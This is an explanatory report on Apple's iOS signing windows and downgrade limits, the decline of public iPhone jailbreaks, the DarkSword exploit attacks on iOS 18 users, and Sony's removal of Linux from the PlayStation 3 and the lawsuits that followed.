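Since the iPhone 5s, iPhones have had a second processor, the Secure Enclave, which protects passcodes and fingerprint or face data. It runs its own firmware, which needs its own ticket and nonce during a restore. In *The unfortunate state of iOS downgrading*, a hobbyist who signs as Cryptic explains that owners could not set this second nonce. They had to install Secure Enclave firmware that Apple was still signing and combine it with the older iOS they wanted. The two sometimes worked together, but any Apple update could end the compatibility.

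With the A12 chip, which first appeared in the iPhone XS and XR, Apple also made the main nonce harder to predict. The phone encrypts the seed with a secret key unique to that phone, so users could no longer work out the nonce from the seed alone. They got round this by setting the seed, reading the nonce their phone produced and requesting a ticket for it.

iOS 16, released in 2022, closed nearly all the remaining gaps on these newer phones. Apple wanted to deliver urgent security fixes without a full update, so it moved many of the system's shared libraries into a component called Cryptex1. This component has its own ticket and its own nonce, and Cryptic knew of no way to keep its seed from changing between restarts. An owner therefore had to install the current Cryptex1 with the old iOS, and this hardly ever worked. With the Cryptex1 from version 16.3.1, versions 16.0 to 16.1.2 wouldn't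 start, and 16.2 froze on the screen where a new user chooses a country.

According to the post, rollback had become impossible on phones with an A12 chip or newer, except between versions as close as 16.3 and 16.3.1. Older phones could still use saved tickets because of a boot ROM flaw. According to Cryptic, the purpose of Cryptex1 is to deliver security fixes faster, so blocking rollbacks may have been a side effect.

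### Windows of about a week

Without a usable saved ticket, an owner can go back to an older version only while Apple is still signing it. heise's *Discontinued* reports that Apple stopped signing iOS 18.6.2 exactly one week after releasing iOS 26, and that a week is its usual delay. Christoffel's *iOS 26.5 won’t let users downgrade to prior update any longer* says Apple waits to see whether the new version has any major problems. The delay serves the same function as the second policy MITRE describes, in which a device accepts old versions until the new one has proved reliable.

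Apple appears to keep to this schedule even when the new version fixes a serious problem. It called iOS 26.5.2 an important security update, but 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release* notes that Apple kept signing older versions for a full week after the update came out.

The table lists six closures from September 2025 to September 2026. The February and April dates come from the MacRumors articles *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* and *iOS 26.4 No Longer Signed by Apple* (2026), and the iOS 27 dates come from MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026).

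| Version | Apple stopped signing it | Newer version | Time since the newer version's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6.2 | 22 September 2025 | 26 | One week |
| 26.2 | 2 February 2026 | 26.2.1 | About a week |
| 26.4 | 15 April 2026 | 26.4.1 | One week |
| 26.4.2 | May 2026 | 26.5 | About a week |
| 26.5 and 26.5.1 | By 7 July 2026 | 26.5.2 | About a week |
| 26.6.2 | 21 September 2026 | 27 | One week |

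Mendes (2026) reports in *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26* that Apple released iOS 26.6.2 on 8 September, so people could install it for only 13 days. Apple also offered a later version, 26.7, to owners who had not moved to iOS 27. But Levytam (2026) points out in *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27* that 26.7 had no file for restoring a phone from a computer, so it didn't help people who wanted to return to iOS 26.

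Apple stops signing ordinary updates one after another, although a signing server could block only the versions with dangerous flaws. Apple's approach is simpler and leaves attackers fewer versions to choose from.

Even while the window is open, going back to the earlier version takes some effort. It isn't available in the phone's settings, so the owner has to download a large file to a computer, connect the phone by cable and erase it. A backup made on the newer version may not work on the older one. The week therefore probably makes little difference to most owners.

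### The last public jailbreaks

In the early 2010s, owners could often jailbreak a new iPhone with one click, but by 2026 recent models had no public jailbreak. The table shows the newest iOS version that public tools could jailbreak on each group of phones. It is based on iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), last updated in August.

| Phones | Chips | Newest version with a public jailbreak |
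|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6s, 7 and first SE | A9, A10 | 15.8.8 |
| iPhone 8 and X | A11 | 16.7.16 |
| iPhone XS and XR | A12 | 18.7.1 |
| iPhone 11 and second SE | A13 | 26.0.1 |
| iPhone 12 to 15 | A14 to A17 Pro | 17.3.1 |
| iPhone 16 and 17 | A18, A19 | None |

For several years, a boot ROM flaw gave older iPhones an advantage. In September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) lists every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X as vulnerable and advises journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with a newer chip. No update could repair the flaw, but Corellium's *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the “Trust, but Can’t Verify” Crisis* explains that iOS 17 no longer ran on the iPhone X, so the exploit could no longer jailbreak a current version on an iPhone. Corellium sells virtual iPhones to security testers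 and has an interest in stressing this, but the dates are not in dispute.

Shortly before iOS 26 came out in 2025, there was still no public jailbreak for any version newer than iOS 16. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon* described a shrinking community in which few developers maintained their tweaks, the small programs that change how a jailbroken phone looks or works. New tweaks had dropped from several a week to one at best.

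In March 2026, DarkSword, an exploit chain that spies had used against iPhones, leaked onto the internet. The main public jailbreak, Dopamine, soon added the chain's kernel exploit as an option (opa334, *Dopamine 2.5b1*). In June, a group called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, the first public boot ROM exploit for iPhones since checkm8. It was a demonstration, not a finished jailbreak. According to Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, it affects every device with an A12 or A13 chip.

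On 7 August Lars Fröder, known as opa334, released Dopamine 3.0. It was the first public jailbreak for iOS 26 and came 326 days after the system's release, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). It covered only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 on devices with A12 or A13 chips, and it did not use usbliter8.

Hackers could still break into newer phones, but they didn't publish the tools. In October 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of Apple's new folding phone, the iPhone Duo, within hours of its launch. Martin (2026), in *L'iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !*, reports that Calif combined two flaws, one in the phone's memory protection, and had released no public tool.

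Two weeks earlier, a developer called johnny had described another method, which gave deep access to an iPhone 18 Pro Max on a test version of iOS 27.2. Johnny explains in *Jailbreak iOS 27* (Martin, 2026) that the flaw was on Apple's servers rather than in the phone. The group had kept it secret to keep Apple from repairing it, but Apple apparently found it anyway. Because the flaw was on a server, one repair closed it for every phone at once, including those whose owners refuse updates.

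### Why public jailbreaks declined

One explanation is that Apple's chips have become harder to attack. *Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) lists the protections in each generation. The A12 added pointer authentication, which makes it harder to divert a program to an attacker's code. From the A15 on, a separate monitor protects the tables that control access to memory, and the A19 also checks for misuse of memory as programs run.

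The same version of iOS can be jailbroken on some chips and not on others, which is good evidence for this explanation. A public tool exists for 26.0.1 on an iPhone 11 but not on an iPhone 12. Both phones have the same features and had the same signing window, so neither explains the difference. But the protections in Apple's guide don't fully explain it either, because the guide groups the iPhone 12's A14 chip with the A12 and A13. The older chips may have had particular flaws that hackers found, as was the case with usbliter8. Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) explains that this exploit doesn't work on the A14 because Apple configured a memory safeguard correctly on that chip.

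Calif's demonstration also suggests that better chips make a jailbreak harder but not impossible. Fewer people can then produce one, and those people may have reasons to keep it private.

The second explanation is that working exploits have become too valuable to give away. DarkSword is the clearest example. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a report by Google's researchers quoted in a post on Apple's developer forum, says that commercial surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups had used the exploit chain since at least November 2025. The jailbreak community got it only after it leaked the following spring, so for months ordinary owners could not use an exploit that already worked. This shows that some users had money and a motive for secrecy, but not what anyone paid. Money isn't the only reason for secrecy, since johnny's group kept its method private to stop Apple from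 fixing it.

Owners may also need jailbreaks less. iClarified lists widgets, multitasking and customisation among the areas where Apple adopted ideas that began as tweaks. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak when European rules have partly opened the iPhone. Falling demand probably explains some of the loss of tweak developers, but the order of events suggests it was not the original cause. According to iDownloadBlog, interest collapsed after iOS 18 had come out and iOS 17 still had no jailbreak. When DarkSword leaked, Dopamine's developer quickly used it, so at least some people were still waiting for an exploit.

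Signing windows can't have caused the decline of jailbreaking on their own. Apple had them from 2009 and added the nonce in 2011, but iClarified dates the golden age of one-click jailbreaks to iOS 6 and 7, which came later. Signing windows do greatly reduce the number of people who can use a new jailbreak, and iOS 16 strengthened this effect by making most rollbacks with saved tickets impossible.

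This mattered for Dopamine 3.0 because the jailbreak came late. By August 2026 Apple had stopped signing iOS 26.0.1 and several later versions, so an iPhone 11 owner who had installed any of the later updates could not go back. To use the new jailbreak on iOS 26, an owner needed a phone that had stayed on one of the first two iOS 26 releases since the previous autumn, without the security fixes Apple had issued since then.

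## The iPhone owners who stayed on iOS 18, and the DarkSword attacks of 2026

A signing window limits what an owner can install, but it has no effect on a phone whose owner installs nothing. Many people stayed on iOS 18 after Apple released its successor, iOS 26, in September 2025. In March 2026, Google's researchers described two sets of attack tools that worked on iPhones with old software, one of which targeted iOS 18. Apple had already fixed the flaws, but most iPhones could get the full set of fixes only by updating to iOS 26.

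### Why people stayed

Some owners stayed on iOS 18 because they disliked Liquid Glass, the most visible change in iOS 26, which made menus and buttons look like translucent glass. Six Colors' *Apple is forcing iPhones to update to iOS 26 to patch security* (2025) also cites software compatibility and a general wariness of major updates. SlashGear's *Unfortunately For Some, These iPhone Models Won't Be Getting iOS 27* (2026) mentions many reports that iOS 26 slowed phones down. In some regions, new age-verification tools also put people off updating, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Issues Rare Patch*.

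Apple reported that about three-quarters of recently released iPhones had moved to iOS 26. iDrop News' *Holding Out on iOS 26?* put the share still on iOS 18 at about 25% in February 2026. That figure may come from subtracting Apple's from 100%, in which case it includes some phones on even older versions. TechRepublic's headline estimated that up to 270 million iPhones could be vulnerable to DarkSword, the attack kit aimed at iOS 18, though far fewer people were probably attacked.

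The blog post *User Agency and Updates* argues that adoption figures reflect Apple's pressure more than individual choice. The writer's wife, who doesn't like Liquid Glass, found that her phone had updated to iOS 26 overnight. People who turn off automatic updates still have to install the newest major version if they want security fixes.

The signing window gave cautious owners another reason to stay on iOS 18, because they could not try iOS 26 and then go back. In the comments on TidBITS' *Apple Offers iOS 18.7.7 Security Update* (2026), a reader described upgrading a relative's iPad from version 18.7.2 to 26.4. The relative disliked the new design, and the reader asked whether a backup would let them go back to the old version. Another reader thought only one iPad model could still be downgraded.

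### Fixes that came with the redesign

Apple usually lets owners stay on the previous major version for a few months and still receive security fixes. According to *User Agency and Updates*, Apple starts pushing them to the new version after about that version's second numbered update.

In December 2025 that update was iOS 26.2, which Apple released alongside iOS 18.7.3. Both fixed two flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that attackers may already have exploited. Owners still on iOS 18 whose phones could run iOS 26 reported that Apple offered them only iOS 26.2. heise online's *iOS 26 Mandatory for Newer iPhones* describes the same restriction.

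Several owners of newer phones told Six Colors that they could get 18.7.3 by joining Apple's public testing programme. Apple had evidently built the update for those phones too, so the restriction was not technically necessary. 9to5Mac later described 18.7.3 as the last iOS 18 update for all iPhones, but several TidBITS readers with newer models were still on 18.7.2 the following spring, which is more consistent with the owners' reports than with 9to5Mac's description.

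### Two exploit kits

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit (a ready-made package of attacks) containing 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1. The victim only had to open a web page, which identified the phone's model and software version and loaded the matching exploits.

Google's researchers tracked three groups using Coruna in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites, where it attacked iPhone users regardless of location and tried to steal their cryptocurrency. The researchers don't know how the kit spread, but they suspect a market in second-hand exploits.

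Apple had fixed the browser flaw used in the February attack more than a year earlier, in iOS 17.3. The exploit was still useful because some people had not updated, and over the year it reached less selective attackers.

DarkSword worked on newer software, iOS 18.4 to 18.7. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* traces its use from November 2025:

- An unidentified group used a fake Snapchat website to attack people in Saudi Arabia.
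- Google linked attacks in Turkey to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and attacks in Malaysia in January 2026 to one of its customers.
- The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna placed DarkSword on Ukrainian websites from at least December to March.

The groups installed different spying programs, which between them could copy messages, location history, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. One could also record through the microphone.

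### Who was exposed

Google's list of the flaws suggests that only some of the people who had stayed on iOS 18 were exposed to DarkSword, though news reports tended to treat them all as exposed. DarkSword was a chain of exploits, each of which gave the attacker the access needed for the next, so it failed if Apple had patched the flaw behind any essential step.

Apple fixed the chain's six flaws in four stages. It fixed one in iOS 18.6 and two more in 18.7.2, which came out on 5 November 2025, the same day as AppleInsider's report. Every attack Google observed needed the two flaws fixed in 18.7.2, because they gave the attacker control of the kernel. Apple fixed another two in 18.7.3 and 26.2, and the last in 26.3.

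An owner who refused iOS 26 but had installed 18.7.2 was therefore probably safe from DarkSword in the form Google found. TidBITS readers had 18.7.2 on an iPhone 12 and an iPhone 13, so people with newer phones had been able to install it. But three of the flaws remained in 18.7.2, and an attacker who found replacements for the two repaired steps could have used those three.

The people in most danger had not even installed iOS 18.7.2. From December, if their phones could run iOS 26, they had to accept its redesign to get the official security fixes, unless they joined the testing programme.

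### A separate patch for iOS 18

On 24 March 2026, six days after Google's report, Apple released iOS 18.7.7 for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, which cannot run iOS 26. At about the same time, somebody posted DarkSword on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which made the kit available to people other than spies and surveillance companies. MacRumors' *Apple to Issue Rare iOS 18 Software Update for DarkSword Exploit* (2026), published on 1 April, dates the leak to the week before.

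On 1 April, Apple extended iOS 18.7.7 to newer models, from the iPhone 11 to the iPhone 16. Apple wrote in *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) that people with automatic updates turned on could now receive the protection automatically, and that the "fixes associated with the DarkSword exploit first shipped in 2025." That is true of most of them, but Google dates the last to iOS 26.3, released in early 2026.

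Vincenzo Iozzo, head of the security company SlashID, thought Apple had acted because the leaked kit was reliable and easy to obtain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat* also quotes his warning that a significant portion of Apple's customers remained vulnerable. Apple had also faced two weeks of growing criticism, which may have influenced the decision.

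Apple still promoted iOS 26. An owner who opened the update screen saw iOS 26.4 first and had to scroll down to the "Also Available" section to find 18.7.7. Several TidBITS readers could not get 18.7.7 through a computer.

The exception lasted for one more update. The table shows which iPhones could get each iOS 18 release. It draws on Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.5 and iPadOS 18.7.5* (2026), the matching notices for iOS 18.7.8, 18.7.9 and 18.7.10, and, for the last row, iPhone24's *iOS 27.2 släppt, äldre iPhone får säkerhetsrättning* (2026).

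| iOS 18 update | Release date | iPhones that could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7.2 | 5 November 2025 | Newer models as well as the XS, XS Max and XR |
| 18.7.3 | December 2025 | XS, XS Max and XR; newer models through the testing programme |
| 18.7.5 | 11 February 2026 | XS, XS Max and XR |
| 18.7.7 | 24 March 2026 | XS, XS Max and XR; newer models from 1 April |
| 18.7.8 | 22 April 2026 | Newer models as well as the XS, XS Max and XR |
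| 18.7.9 | 11 May 2026 | XS, XS Max and XR |
| 18.7.10 | 17 August 2026 | XS, XS Max and XR |
| 18.7.11 | 26 October 2026 | XS, XS Max and XR |

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published how many people installed 18.7.7 after 1 April, or whether attacks declined. Some TidBITS commenters who had refused iOS 26 for months installed the separate patch within days. But these readers follow Apple news closely, and most owners probably never knew they had a choice.

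### The case for bundling and the case against

MacRumors' *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Protect Against DarkSword Exploit* (2026) explains that Apple uses security fixes to push people towards the latest version. If most owners don't much care which version they have, this policy gets them to the safest one quickly. Separate patches for older versions would let more people stay on those versions, and Apple would have to keep producing the patches. The newest version also has defences that a patched older one may lack. Apple's advice page, *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*, recommends iOS 26 for this reason, even though it lists fully updated phones on iOS 15 to 18 as protected against these attacks.

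Apple is also having to release fixes more often. In August 2026 it issued its third security release in three weeks, and MacRumors' *iOS 26.6.1 and macOS Tahoe 26.6.2* (2026) attributes the pace to AI finding flaws faster than Apple's usual schedule could handle. Owners who are cut off from fixes lose more as fixes become more frequent. Supporters of bundling can use this to argue for moving everyone to one version, while opponents can use it to argue against withholding fixes from anyone.

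The work of producing separate fixes is a weak argument for bundling in this case, because Apple was already writing the iOS 18 fixes for the XS and XR, and it released 18.7.7 to the newer phones only eight days later. The adoption figures are also weak evidence for bundling. Three-quarters of recent iPhones moved to iOS 26 within months, but nobody knows how many would have done so if Apple had kept offering separate fixes.

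Bundling a security fix with a new version works badly on people who have decided against that version. In December, an iPhone owner complained in the Apple support forum thread *Apple Explains why iOS 18.7.3 is only available to some users still* that Apple was holding iOS 18 users "hostage", and decided to take the risk and keep avoiding iOS 26. The policy backfired for this owner, whose phone got neither the new version nor the fix.

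Some people who gave in and updated also regretted it. One TidBITS reader had moved several family devices to iOS 26 out of fear of DarkSword, a week before Apple offered the alternative. The reader felt that Apple was teaching its customers to delay, which "doesn't seem like a good lesson". Another called the move to 26.4 a downgrade and wished they had been patient. A few comments can't show how common this reaction was, but it is reasonable, since people who waited got the fix without the redesign, which those who had updated promptly could not remove.

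Bundling probably works on people who are indifferent or forgetful, though automatic updates would reach many of them anyway. It does the most harm to people determined not to upgrade once an exploit becomes public, because it withholds the only fix they are willing to install. Apple made an exception for them in April, but only while DarkSword was in the news. The blog post *iOS 18.7.9 and iPadOS 18.7.9* (2026) concluded in May that Apple seemed to have returned to its earlier policy "after a brief reprieve".

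### Fixes without a full update

Apple can also deliver some fixes separately from new features, which EU rules encourage. Moonlock's *Apple issues "Critical Software" alerts for older iOS devices* describes Background Security Improvements, which change parts of the system without a full update. They use cryptexes, the separately signed components that made rollback so difficult from iOS 16 on.

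Rapid Security Responses, an earlier form of Background Security Improvements, let owners remove a fix after installing it. If the newer system allows this too, owners can remove a fix that causes trouble, but doing so would bring back the flaw, as a rollback does.

This method can spare people a large download, but it doesn't settle how long Apple should support an old major version. In April, Apple used an ordinary update to reach the people on iOS 18.

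### What happened with iOS 27

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, together with iOS 26.7, which contained only security fixes. According to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 26.7 With Security Fixes* (2026), the update screen showed 26.7 as the default and listed iOS 27 as an option at the bottom. MacRumors expected Apple to reverse the order after a few weeks.

Every iPhone that can run iOS 26 can also run iOS 27, so on iPhones the separate iOS 26 fixes serve only people who have not moved to the new version. Apple released two more, iOS 26.7.1 on 28 September and iOS 26.7.2 in late October. The first repaired a flaw that attackers had probably used against a small number of people, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). In *iOS26.7.2アップデート内容と不具合を解説、134件の脆弱性を修正*, Funaki (2026) counted 134 repaired flaws in the second, 14 of them in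 the kernel.

By version number, this is more generous than the previous year's practice, because Apple released iOS 26.7.2 alongside iOS 27.2, whereas in 2025 the separate fixes stopped at iOS 26.2. By date, there is no difference yet, since Apple did not cut off the newer phones until December 2025. The next update, iOS 27.3, was still in testing on 30 November, according to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026). Its release will show whether people who stay on iOS 26 can still get fixes.

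For people who never left iOS 18, nothing has changed since May. The October update for iOS 18 fixed a flaw that attackers may already have used against selected people, but Apple offered it only for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR. Someone with an iPhone 12 on iOS 18 has to upgrade to a newer major version of iOS to get that fix.

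## Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3

Apple withheld security fixes to press iPhone owners into accepting a redesign. Sony had applied harsher pressure in April 2010 with a PlayStation 3 update that removed the ability to run Linux, a feature it had advertised. Consoles without the update could no longer use Sony's online service. Owners sued, and the case lasted eight years.

### A console that could run Linux

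The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS. It let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, alongside Sony's and choose which to start. Under Linux, the console worked as an ordinary computer, and people could run programs they had written themselves. As on the Xbox 360, a hypervisor had ultimate control, and it blocked Linux from using some of the hardware.

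Sony encouraged this use. Michael Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, notes that it sponsored a version of Linux for the console. According to the Northern District of California's *In re Sony PS3 Other OS Litigation* (2011), the owners who later sued said Sony had advertised four main features besides playing games: OtherOS, the Blu-ray player, online play through the PlayStation Network, and updates that would maintain and improve the console. They also quoted Sony officials as saying that the PlayStation 3 "is clearly a computer".

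Most owners probably never used OtherOS, but researchers valued the console as a cheap source of computing power. The US Air Force built a cluster of about 1,760 consoles. A reader commenting on Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), the announcement that ended OtherOS, said the Air Force's uses included combining radar images into sharper ones, processing video and building computers with brain-like properties. Another reader said Sony lost about $250 on each console and expected to earn it back on games and films. If so, Sony lost money on buyers who wanted only Linux.

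In September 2009 Sony launched a slimmer model without OtherOS. It assured owners of the original model that they would keep the feature, but withdrew it seven months later.

### Hotz's attack and Sony's response

George Hotz, a 20-year-old known online as geohot, was famous for making the iPhone work on networks other than AT&T's. In January 2010 he announced that he had broken into the PlayStation 3, which nobody had managed in the more than three years since its release. He told The Register that it had taken him five weeks (*Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open*, 2010). He used a hardware change and software to gain control of the console's entire memory, including the hypervisor's.

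Hotz got in through OtherOS, according to a Guardian article quoted in Linux Today's *PlayStation 3 hack*. He started from Linux, which Sony allowed him to run, and got past the hypervisor that was supposed to confine it. The method took about 15 minutes and often failed. He at first kept the details from Sony, then published parts of the exploit and left others to continue. The exploit did not let people play copied games, though Hotz acknowledged that it might lead to that.

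Sony announced update 3.21 on 28 March and released it on 1 April. It gave "security concerns" as the reason for removing OtherOS and did not elaborate. According to the owners' complaint, Sony later admitted that it wanted to protect the games and films sold for the console. The owners alleged that its real aim was to save money. The timing supports Sony's explanation, since Hotz had announced his success less than three months before the update closed the route he used. But the threat was mainly to Sony and its publishers, as nobody appears to have used OtherOS to attack an owner.

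### Losing Linux or losing the network

Sony told owners that they could choose not to update, and listed the consequences.

| | Owner installs 3.21 | Owner refuses 3.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Gone, along with access to files stored under it | Still works |
| PlayStation Network, including online play and chat | Available | Lost |
| Games and Blu-ray films that require 3.21 or later | Play | Do not play |
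| Older games and films | Play | Play |
| Copy-protected video from a home media server | Available | Lost |
| New features in later updates | Available | Lost |

CRN's *PlayStation 3 Firmware Upgrade Eliminates "Other Operating System" Option* quoted Sony's head of public relations in Europe, who wrote that for most people the update "won't have any impact on how you use your PS3". That was probably true of people who only played games, if the update installed properly. Linux Pro Magazine's *Playstation 3 Update Locks Out Linux and Ubuntu, Bricks Consoles* (2010) described complaints of slow connections, trouble with controllers and downloads that never finished.

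The update was optional in that Sony could not delete Linux from a console unless its owner installed 3.21. It still forced owners to give up either Linux or online play, both of which they had paid for. As publishers released discs that required newer firmware, a console on the old version could also play a shrinking share of new games. The model then on sale had no OtherOS. Nintendo also requires recent firmware for online play, but Switch owners who update don't normally lose an advertised function.

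The pressure to update worked only on owners who wanted the features Sony withheld from those who refused. The Air Force did not need the PlayStation Network, so it could choose not to install the update. Its laboratory was still disappointed, because it would have difficulty replacing consoles that broke.

### The dismissal of 2011

Anthony Ventura, a PlayStation 3 owner, filed the first lawsuit on 27 April 2010. Six more followed, and the court combined them into a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

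In February 2011 Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed all but one of the claims, though he allowed the owners to revise them. Sony had argued that it could not be liable after its one-year warranty ended, since an owner whose console broke down completely then would get nothing either. Seeborg was not convinced, because he thought the law might reasonably treat a maker that deliberately disables a working feature differently from one whose product wears out.

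In December 2011, Judge Seeborg dismissed the entire revised case, *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, in the Northern District of California. The owners had argued that if Toyota disabled the batteries in its hybrids, it would not matter whether the warranties had expired. Seeborg instead imagined that Toyota had advertised access to an amusement park where its customers could drive without a speed limit, and later admitted hybrids only if their owners let it disable the battery. Anyone who refused would still have a working hybrid. Similarly, a PlayStation owner who refused update 3.21 still had a console that played games from discs and ran Linux.

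In Seeborg's view, the owners therefore needed a right to the PlayStation Network as well as to OtherOS, and they had not shown one. Sony could have closed the network. The owners' choice may have been difficult, he wrote, "but it was still a choice." He cited the Air Force's plan to keep using its consoles as evidence that Sony had not forced anyone to give up Linux.

The amusement park analogy works well for the online service but poorly for new discs. A game on a disc runs on the owner's own console, but an owner who refused the update could not play new games that required it.

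### The appeal, claim by claim

On 6 January 2014, three Ninth Circuit appeal judges revived six of the fifteen claims (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*). At this stage they had to assume that the owners' account was true and ask whether it would entitle the owners to a legal remedy, so they did not decide whether Sony had broken the law. They also marked the decision as not setting a precedent.

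| No. | Claim | Result | The judges' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach of an express warranty | Fails | Sony spoke of a ten-year life for the console, but never promised both features for ten years. Its one-year warranty had run out. |
| 2 | Breach of the implied warranty that goods suit their ordinary purpose | Fails | The owners did not allege that running Linux and playing online were together an ordinary purpose of a console. They said this set the PlayStation 3 apart from its rivals. |
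| 3 | Breach of the implied warranty that goods suit a buyer's particular purpose | Fails | The owners did not allege that Sony had reason to know of any such purpose. |
| 4 | Breach of the federal warranty act | Fails | It depended on the state warranty claims, and Sony had guaranteed the two features for no stated period. |
| 5, 6 | Misdescribing a product's characteristics or quality | Go ahead | Sony's statements were likely to mislead buyers, who relied on them and paid more as a result. |
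| 7 | Advertising goods with intent not to sell them as advertised | Fails | The owners alleged that Sony knew it could remove the feature, not that it planned to. |
| 8 | Unconscionable contract terms | Fails | The owners argued this only in a footnote, and no contract had promised them both features. |
| 9 | False advertising | Goes ahead | The advertising was likely to deceive the public, and buyers lost money. |
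| 10 | Unfair competition: fraudulent practices | Goes ahead | The same reason as for false advertising. |
| 11 | Unfair competition: unlawful practices | Goes ahead | The misdescription claims, if proved, would supply the unlawful act. |
| 12 | Unfair competition: unfair practices | Goes ahead | Buyers suffered a substantial loss that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. |
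| 13 | Breach of the federal computer misuse law | Fails | The owners had installed the update voluntarily. |
| 14 | Conversion, or wrongful control of another's property | Fails | The owners did not argue it on appeal. |
| 15 | Unjust enrichment | Fails | Other legal remedies were adequate, and the owners gave too little detail about money they had prepaid to Sony. |

The surviving claims concerned what Sony had told people before they bought the console. For now, it was enough that Sony had advertised OtherOS and the PlayStation Network together and charged more because of it. The owners did not need to show that Sony had promised to keep OtherOS forever or that they had a right to the network, so the claims avoided the objection on which Seeborg had based his dismissal.

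The appeal judges also gave two different answers on whether the update was optional. Under the computer misuse law, owners had installed it voluntarily, so Sony had not accessed their consoles without permission. Under the law on unfair practices, owners could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they would have lost access to the network if they had refused the update. The two answers are compatible, since a person can agree to an update without having an acceptable alternative.

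### Two settlements

In June 2016 Sony agreed to pay $55 to each owner who could prove they had used OtherOS. Other buyers of the original model could get $9 if they said the update had harmed them or that they had bought the console with OtherOS in mind (Reisinger, 2016, *Here's How Much You'll Get From Sony's PlayStation 3 Bungle*). Sony had sold about ten million consoles in the United States, at $400 to $600 each. It did not limit the number of claims, and a lawyer for the owners told Courthouse News that payments could in theory reach tens of millions of dollars (*Unlimited PS3 Settlement Gets Tentative OK*).

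Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California provisionally approved this plan in September 2016 (*In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*, 2016). The owners' lawyers later counted 2,346 claims for $55 and 8,970 for $9, together about one for every 900 consoles (Fisher, Pizzirusso and Fauth, 2017, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Renewed Motion for Preliminary Approval*). Paying them all would have cost Sony about $210,000, while the settlement allowed up to $2.25 million for the lawyers.

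In January 2017 Gonzalez Rogers refused final approval. She was most concerned about the low number of claims, and she thought the process demanded too much proof for such small sums. The administrator had rejected a quarter of the $55 claims for insufficient evidence. One accepted form of proof was a picture of Linux running on the console, but people who no longer had the console or had installed 3.21 could not take a new one. She also asked why claimants needed receipts or serial numbers when Sony could check its own records. Both sides argued that few people claimed because few had cared about OtherOS, but she found too little evidence for this.

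The judge approved a new settlement on 8 June 2018, in the Northern District of California's *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Sony paid a fixed $3.75 million, which also covered $1.25 million for the lawyers, $3,500 for each of the five owners who had represented the rest, and administrative costs. Claimants no longer had to prove that they had used Linux. They only had to identify their console or account and declare that they had used OtherOS, had known about it or believed the update had harmed them.

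Each claimant would receive an equal share of what remained, up to $65. If the scheme cost $400,000 to run, the top of the lawyers' estimate, this left

**$3,750,000 − $1,250,000 − $17,500 − $400,000 = $2,082,500,**

enough to pay $65 to about 32,000 people. If more people claimed, each would receive less.

Sony admitted no wrongdoing. Everyone covered by the settlement gave up the right to sue over whether Sony's licence allowed it to remove features, so the case ended without a ruling on that question.

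One European owner did better without going to court. Readers of Sony's blog reported in 2010 that Amazon had refunded the owner £84, about a fifth of the console's price, and that the owner had kept the console. The owner had cited an EU directive that requires goods to match the seller's description.

### Did the removal provoke the hackers?

By January 2011 hackers had broken the PlayStation 3's security so thoroughly that people could make their own software pass as Sony's. Many of the hackers blamed this on Sony's removal of OtherOS, but the sequence of events only partly supports that explanation.

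| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | Sony launches the slim model without OtherOS |
| End of 2009 | Hotz says he is trying to break into the console |
| January 2010 | Hotz announces that he has succeeded |
| 1 April 2010 | Update 3.21 removes OtherOS from the original model |
| August 2010 | An Australian company announces PSJailbreak, a USB device that lets the console run copied games and homebrew |
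| 29 December 2010 | The hacker group fail0verflow explains how to defeat the console's security |
| Early January 2011 | Hotz publishes the console's master key |

Hotz's first attack came before update 3.21 and was probably one of the reasons for it, so the update cannot have provoked the attack. Steil argues that Hotz already had a motive because the slim model could not run Linux. Hotz gave a simpler reason, telling The Register that "it's a win for me just to do it."

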